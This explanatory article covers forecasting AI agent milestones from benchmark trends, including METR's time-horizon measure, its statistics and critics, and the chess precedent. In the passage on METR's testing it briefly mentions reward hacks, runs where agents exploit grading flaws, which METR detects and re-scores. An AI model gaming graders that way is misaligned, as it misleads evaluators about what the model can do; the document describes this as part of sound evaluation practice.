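# Forecasting AI agent milestones from benchmark trends, and whether single tasks are valid proxies

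## What it means to forecast an AI agent milestone

Forecasting AI agent milestones means estimating when an AI system will first do a specified thing, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. The milestone might be finishing a particular video game or completing a software project that would take an engineer a week. Forecasters usually start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading them, and extend the trend in scores to future models. These forecasts matter to planners. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to choose in advance which observable events should lead them to revise their assumptions about AI. One of their examples is AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own.

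### Agents, models and scaffolds

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot press a button or open a file. An agent is a language model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, other software carries the action out, the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats as the agent works towards a goal. The software around the model is the scaffold. It includes the standing instructions, the memory, the tools and sometimes maps or helper models. (Many developers call it a harness.)

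A single turn of a game shows how the model and the scaffold divide the work. In February 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published results from Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red*, an old Game Boy game in which the player explores a world and fights with captured creatures. David Hershey, who built the project, released a small version of the code. According to his *Claude Plays Pokemon*, the scaffold captures a screenshot from the emulator (the program that runs the game), reads facts about the game's state from the emulator's memory, and sends both to Claude. Claude replies with an explanation and a command, and the scaffold executes the command and starts again. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* quotes one such explanation, which came before a single button press. Claude had met a wild Zubat on its way to a map square and reasoned that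 it should flee to save its resources.

Tens of thousands of these turns produce far more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold also needs somewhere to keep notes. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists a basic memory among the things the company supplied. Whatever Claude writes there affects its later turns, for better or worse. Engadget reports that on one run, Claude deleted all its notes on a cave because it mistakenly believed it had already found the way through.

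The division of labour between the model and the scaffold matters because a developer can move work from one to the other. Claude often misread the pixelated screen, so Hershey let it read the game's memory. He could also have programmed a complete route for it to follow, but then finishing the game would have tested only whether Claude can follow instructions. In either case, "Claude finished the game" would be true. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the general point that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

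### Scores, milestones and general ability

A forecast can be about a benchmark score, such as the score on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark gives an agent reported bugs from popular open-source programs and accepts a fix only if the program then passes its tests. Anthropic notes that scores rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year. Scores are plentiful and easy to plot, but they can understate what an agent can do. A competent agent fails when a task doesn't say where to save a file but the grading software looks in only one place. One Claude model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

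A forecast can also be about a milestone, a stated achievement that an AI system either has or has not reached by a given date. A milestone is reached only once, and readers can understand it without training in statistics.

Most people want to know how well AI systems would do across the whole range of human work. Nobody measures this general ability directly, so forecasters use benchmark scores and milestones as proxies for it. The forecast also depends heavily on how general ability is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

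### What the numbers on forecasting platforms mean

Many milestone forecasts come from websites that collect predictions from the public, and Metaculus is one of the best known. Its users give a probability for each question and can revise it until the question closes. The site combines their answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the site's own example, three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60% (the mean would be 53%). If the person at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, even though the other two forecasts are unchanged. A median is meant to resist extreme answers, but in a small group it can jump when one person leaves.

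For questions about when something will happen, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. A median of March 2028 means the community thinks the event is as likely to happen before that month as after it (or never). This is a much weaker claim than "the event will happen in March 2028". The site also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles, which are often more informative than the median. If they are 2027 and 2035, the forecasters are very uncertain about the date.

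Forecasters who give a milestone a 70% chance may have judged well even if it does not arrive, so the test is calibration over many questions. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that events to which its community gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community on questions that resolved in 2021. That is a good record, but it covers many topics. Far fewer forecasts about advanced AI have resolved, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses.

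Prediction markets produce a probability through trading. On Manifold, which uses play money, a "yes" share pays one unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who sees a price of 0.50 and believes the chance is 60% expects to gain 0.10 on each share, so she buys, and her purchase pushes the price up. When nobody expects to profit from further trading, the price summarises what the traders believe.

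Researchers disagree somewhat about how well it does so. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, modelled traders who hold different beliefs and are indifferent to risk, and showed that the price only narrows their average belief to an interval centred on the price. If all traders stake equal sums, a price of 0.60 means that 60% of them believe the chance is above 0.60, but not how far above, so their average belief could lie anywhere from 36% to 84%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the price is usually close to the average belief across a broad class of models. For most purposes one can read the price as a probability, though a difference of a few points between two markets probably means little.

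### Why every question needs resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecasted event happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract that forecasters agree to when they take part, and it scores everyone by the text. A question's background information does not override the criteria. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. Nobody receives a score in either case.

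The question "Will an AI agent finish *Pokémon Red* by the end of the year?" leaves several conditions undefined. Finishing could mean beating the last opponents or collecting every creature. The question also doesn't specify whether the scaffold may read the game's memory or supply a map, whether a person may step in when the agent gets stuck, or how many attempts the developer may make. Two forecasters could agree about what models will be able to do and still give very different probabilities because they assumed different scaffolds. Metaculus advises question writers to think about how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened, which is hard to do for software that nobody has written yet.

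However, making a question more precise can change what it measures. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and as a better one it asks for the country's score in a particular annual report on political freedom. Everyone can agree on the answer to the second question, but the score is only a proxy for collapse. Manifold instead lets a market's creator resolve it by their own judgement, though moderators can overturn the decision in exceptional cases. This keeps the question closer to what its creator meant, but traders must also predict how the creator will judge the outcome.

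### From past scores to general ability

A typical argument about agents has three steps, any of which can be wrong even if the others are right. First, scores have risen at a certain rate, so future models will reach certain scores. Second, a model with those scores will complete a certain task. Third, a system that completes that task has a certain general ability.

Extrapolating from past scores to future ones fails if progress speeds up or slows down. It also fails when a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in it and the scores no longer distinguish between them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Scores on one benchmark also don't predict scores on the next. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a forecaster in 2013 who could have projected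 speech recognition scores two years ahead but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. The evaluator METR devised its time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, partly to put old and new tests on one scale.

Whether an agent completes a particular task depends on its scaffold and a good deal of chance, as well as the ability its benchmark score measures. A score averages over many tasks and attempts, whereas a milestone is a single event, and how the two relate depends on the milestone's wording. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. But an agent that finishes a game in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent attempts, so it may reach a milestone that requires only one success well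 before anyone would call it reliable. Long tasks add a further difficulty because an early mistake, such as deleting notes, can spoil everything that comes after it.

The inference from the task to general ability is the hardest to check, because it depends on a belief about what the task requires. Success is strong evidence of general ability if only a broadly capable system could do the task, but it may show little beyond the ability to do that task if a narrow method is enough. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had passed human performance on one reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. The best-known failure of this inference is much older and concerns chess.

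### The chess precedent

Chess had long stood for intelligence in the West, and the founders of AI research treated it as a model problem. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of those founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered no, because any program that good would be generally intelligent, not just a chess player, and as temperamental as a person. As Davis recounts in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter thought such a program might decline a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

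In February 1996, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost the first game of a match against IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, told his students that year that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. In May 1997, an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games, and McDermott (1997) wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the match had proved him and many others wrong.

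Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and using a formula to rate the positions it reached. A player has up to 38 legal moves a turn, according to the Computer History Museum, so looking four moves ahead means considering about two million lines of play. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning drops a move once the program has found a strong reply to it, which cuts the effective choice to around six moves a turn and the total to about 1,300 lines. Programmers had known these techniques for decades, but Deep Blue applied them faster, examining 200 million positions a second on 512 processors, according to Time. None of this carried over to other tasks. Davis wrote between the two matches that the program could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?"

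Simon correctly predicted that a machine would become chess champion, but he was wrong about the date by three decades, as the Los Angeles Times (2005) observed. He had also expected the machine to consider moves selectively, somewhat as human players do. Hofstadter misjudged what the milestone would show. He believed that a machine would need general intelligence to reach the top of chess, but engineers built one that got there without it. He conceded this after the first match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, and compared the machine's play to flying without flapping one's wings.

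Simon drew a different lesson, telling the same reporter that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking, since the program discarded useless moves much as a person does. Davis thought Hofstadter was wrong about chess but right about minds. He argued that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses in 1996 because he could step outside the game and look at it from above, and that a reasoner with this ability would still be far more adaptable than one without it, even if a later machine won. Both views are compatible with what matters to a forecaster, that no one could infer from the title of champion what else the machine could do.

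The verdict on Deep Blue may not apply directly to language models, because IBM's engineers built Deep Blue for one game, while Claude is a general-purpose model that nobody trained specifically to play *Pokémon Red*. Anthropic's customers also use Claude to build their own agents. Anthropic presented the game as a sign of a broader ability to stay focused and pursue open-ended goals, which would be useful in other agents. Hershey was more guarded. He told Engadget that a tiny set of added skills might be enough for Claude to beat the game, and that the game would then no longer be an interesting benchmark.

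## Measuring agents by how long tasks take people

METR's time horizon is a scale that should outlast any single benchmark. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and estimates the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

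METR chose length because agents often can do each step of a job but fail when they have to string many steps together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's March 2025 announcement, reports that the models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about 4 hours.

According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), human time also provides a common but imperfect scale for comparing very different tasks. People can solve in seconds some spatial puzzles that AI systems fail, while other tasks would take a person extremely long and a machine very little time. Human time predicts an agent's success only on average, and only for the kinds of task for which someone has tested the relationship.

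### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that grades the result. Short tasks include looking up a fact on the web, and longer ones include training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). Each task must be a single piece of work that is hard to divide, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

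METR then hires people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Dropping the failures can make a task look too short, because the people who gave up may be those who would have needed the longest.

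To test the agent, METR's staff then connect the model to a scaffold, try it on a small separate set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. In the main test, the agent attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. The staff also search for reward hacks, runs where the agent exploited a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work, and re-score them. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

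A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it ran several models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes under the old system and 6.0 minutes under the new one. METR concluded that the old scaffold had probably helped GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, perform slightly better, although the differences for most tasks and models were small.

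Finally, METR fits a curve to the results that relates the agent's probability of success to the logarithm of human time. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

### The formula and the 80% horizon

Let t be the time a task takes people, h the agent's 50% horizon, and β a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is

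P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, which gives a probability of one half. The expression is positive for shorter tasks, so their probability is above one half, and negative for longer tasks, so theirs is below. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from 1 hour to 2 reduces the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from 10 hours to 20.

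The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. With base-2 logarithms for the task lengths, setting β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal to 1.386 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

With an illustrative slope of β = 0.7, the exponent is about −1.98, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has even odds on a 12-hour task, odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on a 6-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 3-hour task. On a 24-hour task, its chance of success is about 33%.

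METR's original method fits a separate slope for each agent, and these slopes vary. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours at 50%, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours at 80%. Together, these imply a slope of about 0.7. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the threshold. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

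Some of this variation may be noise. In work for METR, Alexander Barry found that a single slope for all agents predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. With one slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so the ranking of agents no longer depends on the threshold.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task. Many readers take it to mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours, but the agent's own working time isn't part of the calculation. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent might therefore finish a 12-hour task in an hour or two. Another might run for days on a task a person could do in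 an afternoon, and those days wouldn't count toward its horizon.

The 12 hours is also how long the work would take a newcomer. METR's testers see each task for the first time, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task of that length. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve, an agent's runs on a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but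 the actual share was 83%.

When a milestone allows many attempts, an agent with a one-in-ten success rate has good odds of succeeding within ten tries only if the attempts are independent. If that rate is an average over tasks the agent nearly always completes and tasks it never completes, ten attempts at a task of the second kind will probably all fail.

### Three task suites and the models' horizons

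The March 2025 suite had 170 tasks. They came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems; HCAST, a more varied set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks; and SWAA, a new set of short software tasks. Only 14 took people 8 hours or more. This became a problem as models improved, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) stated that the organisation had to build much longer tasks.

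By then METR had already released version 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228, and the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose to 31. Some of the tasks it changed had confusing descriptions or faulty grading, and others were easy to cheat on. Several horizons changed considerably even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the new estimates were still inside the old confidence intervals, but anyone forecasting when a model will reach a given horizon has to specify the version of the suite.

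METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. METR's staff score the open-ended tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation.

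The table below gives horizons from the series before that update. The exact figures are METR's from January 2026. The rounded figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which is the Faster, Please! figure.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
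| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
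| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. In April, Lee put GPT-5 at about 3 hours, half an hour less than in the table.

The last model METR added to the series was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. For newer models, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest publicly available ones in late 2026. As Naam explains, Todd worked this out from a capability index that Anthropic maintains; he did not run the models on timed tasks.

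### Why the estimates become unstable near saturation

To estimate where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures to mark the limit of its ability. METR's estimate for the model was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had many tasks that could set a lower limit on the model's ability but very few that could set an upper one.

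A made-up example shows how sensitive the number becomes. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks that take people 16 hours, and the suite has nothing longer. The 50% point then lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated from the slope of the curve. A slope of 0.7 puts it at about 24 hours and a slope of 0.4 at about 32. If the agent had solved 70% of those tasks instead, which is about three more tasks in a suite with around 30 long ones, the two answers would be 37 hours and 69 hours.

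METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. Adding more long tasks narrows the intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate in the first version of the suite and 2.3 times in version 1.1. But three months after Opus 4.5, a stronger model had again reached the top of the range the suite can measure.

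David Rein, a METR researcher who worked on the measure, wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. The model's result, at the edge of the reliable range, is good evidence that it could do more than its predecessors, but very weak evidence of how much more.

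### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve f, the same for every model, that can bend but never go down:

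log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here α is the ability of a particular model, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's formula is the special case where f is a straight line. In a more elaborate version, Nguyen and Fithian also let each task be harder or easier than its length suggests, much as school exam designers estimate each question's difficulty from who gets it right.

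The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Most of the gap between GPT-4 and o1 in the table above falls in the flat part of the curve.

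To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth they held out. Both of their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. The gains were largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes the 2026 figures. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the finding that horizons have grown exponentially. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so the method does not build that growth in.

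They found that each model's ability α, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The result is less reassuring for tasks longer than a day, because difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time. If f has another flat stretch between, say, 2 days and 2 weeks, horizons could shoot up with little change in ability. A steep stretch could make real progress look like stagnation. Fitting a straight line would not reveal either. Gregory Lewis argues more broadly, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of extra capability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer.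 If he is right, statements such as "progress has doubled in speed" are about the chosen measure and may not hold for capability itself.

### The critics and METR's replies

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks are representative and that its human times are sound. Other critics dispute both. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He calls the tasks contrived, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can grade all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few carry a penalty for a mistake. METR accepts this description, saying that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Witkin and METR disagree about how much the measure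 is worth despite these differences.

Many people find the 50% threshold lenient, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. Witkin points out that horizons at 80% have grown at a similar rate but are much shorter. METR publishes both figures and replies that a much stricter threshold would be hard to measure. With the illustrative slope of 0.7, the 99% horizon is about one ninety-fifth of the 50% horizon, so for an agent with a 12-hour horizon it would be under 8 minutes. METR would need a large number of very short tasks to estimate it precisely, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate, since failures caused by broken tasks look the same as the agent's own mistakes. This is a good reason to measure at 50%, but the 80% figure is still the better starting point for judging when agents can work without supervision.

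A more serious weakness is that many of the human times are estimates. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. The share is much higher among the long tasks that determine the horizons of the newest models. In version 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the other 26. Its confidence intervals don't account for errors in these estimates, because they reflect only the choice of tasks and random variation between runs.

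METR itself disclosed the count. It had also checked its approach in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported software bugs whose repair times other people had estimated. Horizons on that benchmark also grew exponentially, but considerably faster. METR suspects this is partly because the estimates left out the time an engineer needs to learn the code, which makes up a larger share of a short task than of a long one. The check supports the claim of exponential growth, but it also shows that the measured rate can depend on how human time is estimated.

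Witkin's remaining complaint is that the testers are an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals who mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests that they were competent but not that they were representative, and about four attempts per task is few. They also lack context, which probably matters more than where they studied. Naam says a specialist in the relevant field could be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, and METR agrees that its times are probably too long for people who know the work.

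METR's main defence is that such errors matter little to a forecast. It calculated in 2025 that even if all its times were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which agents reach a given level would shift by only about two years. That is correct if the error is the same factor at every task length. But suppose an insider is twice as fast as METR's testers on a task that takes the testers 1 hour, and ten times as fast on one that takes them 30 hours. An agent whose horizon rises from 1 hour to 30 on METR's scale would then have gone from half an hour to 3 hours of an insider's work, a sixfold gain instead of a thirtyfold one.

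## Extending the trend to future models

To predict the time horizons of next year's models, a forecaster plots the horizons of existing models against their release dates, fits a line and extends it. The calculation is short, and most of the disagreement comes from decisions the forecaster makes before starting it.

METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + b × d.

Here h is a model's 50% horizon and d is its release date, counted in months. Adding one to the left side doubles the horizon, so the doubling time is 1/b months, and a straight line on this scale means exponential growth. The regression picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the models.

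Two models are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from February 2019, at about two seconds and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at around three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or 12.4 doublings, in 78 months, which works out to one doubling every 6.3 months. METR gets nearly the same answer, 196 days or 6.4 months, from all the record-setting models since 2019, though it describes the figure as 7 months.

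### What goes into a doubling time

The starting year affects the extrapolation most. On version 1.1 of its task suite, METR's doubling time is 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models since 2024. The first figure is higher because horizons hardly grew in 2023. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes that March, and a newer version had one of 3.6 minutes in November. From the March 2023 model to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the doubling time is about 5 months, compared with 3.8 months from the November 2023 model.

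Starting the trend at a later date uses data that more closely resemble the present but leaves few models to fit. METR counts only 11 state-of-the-art models in version 1.1, and it gives no confidence interval for the trend since 2024.

The choice of tasks also changes the slope. On the original suite, horizons doubled every 165 days when measured from 2023 and every 109 days from 2024. Version 1.1 made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of older models and raising those of recent ones.

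Forecasters must also choose which models to plot. METR fits its trend to models that set a record when they came out, which makes sense if the forecast is about the best agent available. Plotting every model would mix in small, cheap ones not built to set records. But when the measurements are this noisy, some models hold a record partly by luck, and a company that releases models more often will produce more records. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, therefore repeats its analysis with other selections. One uses only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another uses the best score available on each day, and a variant of it draws a straight line between records so that frequent releases do not look like faster progress. Epoch AI found that its broad conclusions held under every selection.

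### From 5 hours to the end of 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of about 5 hours. Thirteen months later, at the end of December 2026, a doubling time of T months gives

5 hours × 2^(13/T).

| Doubling time | METR data behind it | Horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, version 1.1 | 41 hours |
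| 3.6 months | Models since 2024, original suite | 61 hours |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, version 1.1 | about 110 hours |

All four rows use METR's measurements and the same starting model, yet the highest forecast is six times the lowest. The forecast in a single row is also very uncertain, because METR's interval for the 4.3-month doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives 27 to 65 hours. Even with the doubling time fixed at 4.3 months, METR's interval for the starting model, Opus 4.5, gives 23 to 99 hours. METR could not have confirmed any of the four forecasts with version 1.1, which is unreliable above 16 hours.

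Forecasts of dates look better behaved. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Taking a working month as 167 hours, an agent that starts at 5 hours needs about five more doublings. It gets there in late 2028 with a 7-month doubling time, in September 2027 with 4.3 months and around the end of May 2027 with 3.6. A forecaster who is wrong about the horizon by a factor of three may be wrong about the date by only a year or so. (This is the same arithmetic that lets METR shrug off large errors in its human times.)

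### Exponential, faster or levelling off

A doubling time is only worth extrapolating if growth stays exponential. METR bases its case for this mainly on past data. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that keeps speeding up and reaches infinity at a finite date.

Some forecasters nevertheless expect faster-than-exponential growth, because the doubling times in the table above get shorter with every later start year. Under steady exponential growth, they would be about the same whichever year one started from. These forecasters also argue that growth will speed up because AI systems help to build their successors. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research, uses this mechanism. However, a single shift to a steeper exponential in 2024 would produce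 the same pattern of doubling times. With a dozen or so noisy points, it is hard to distinguish a single shift from continuous acceleration.

A sigmoid, or S-curve, rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that it describes METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted

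h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where σ is the logistic function from METR's horizon formula and γ is the ceiling that horizons approach. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve is at half its ceiling. Their fit put that point at 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow. The mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, this means a typical miss of about 5 minutes instead of 18.

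That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 3-hour horizon counts for far more than getting GPT-4 completely wrong, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why growth should slow. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, companies have trained models to reason through a problem in text before answering. In the theory, reasoning is a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model, and each follows its own sigmoid. On this account, the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids grows exponentially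 at first, slows as each component levels off, and flattens once the last one has. On this view, extrapolating METR's line means assuming further breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

The single sigmoid has since failed, because newer models have passed its ceiling. The ceiling is twice the curve's height in June 2025, when the record lay between o3's 94 minutes in April and the 109 minutes of xAI's Grok 4 in July, both on the original suite. The ceiling is therefore roughly 3 to 3.6 hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's data stop at a model released a few days before Opus 4.5. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May at 16 hours or more.

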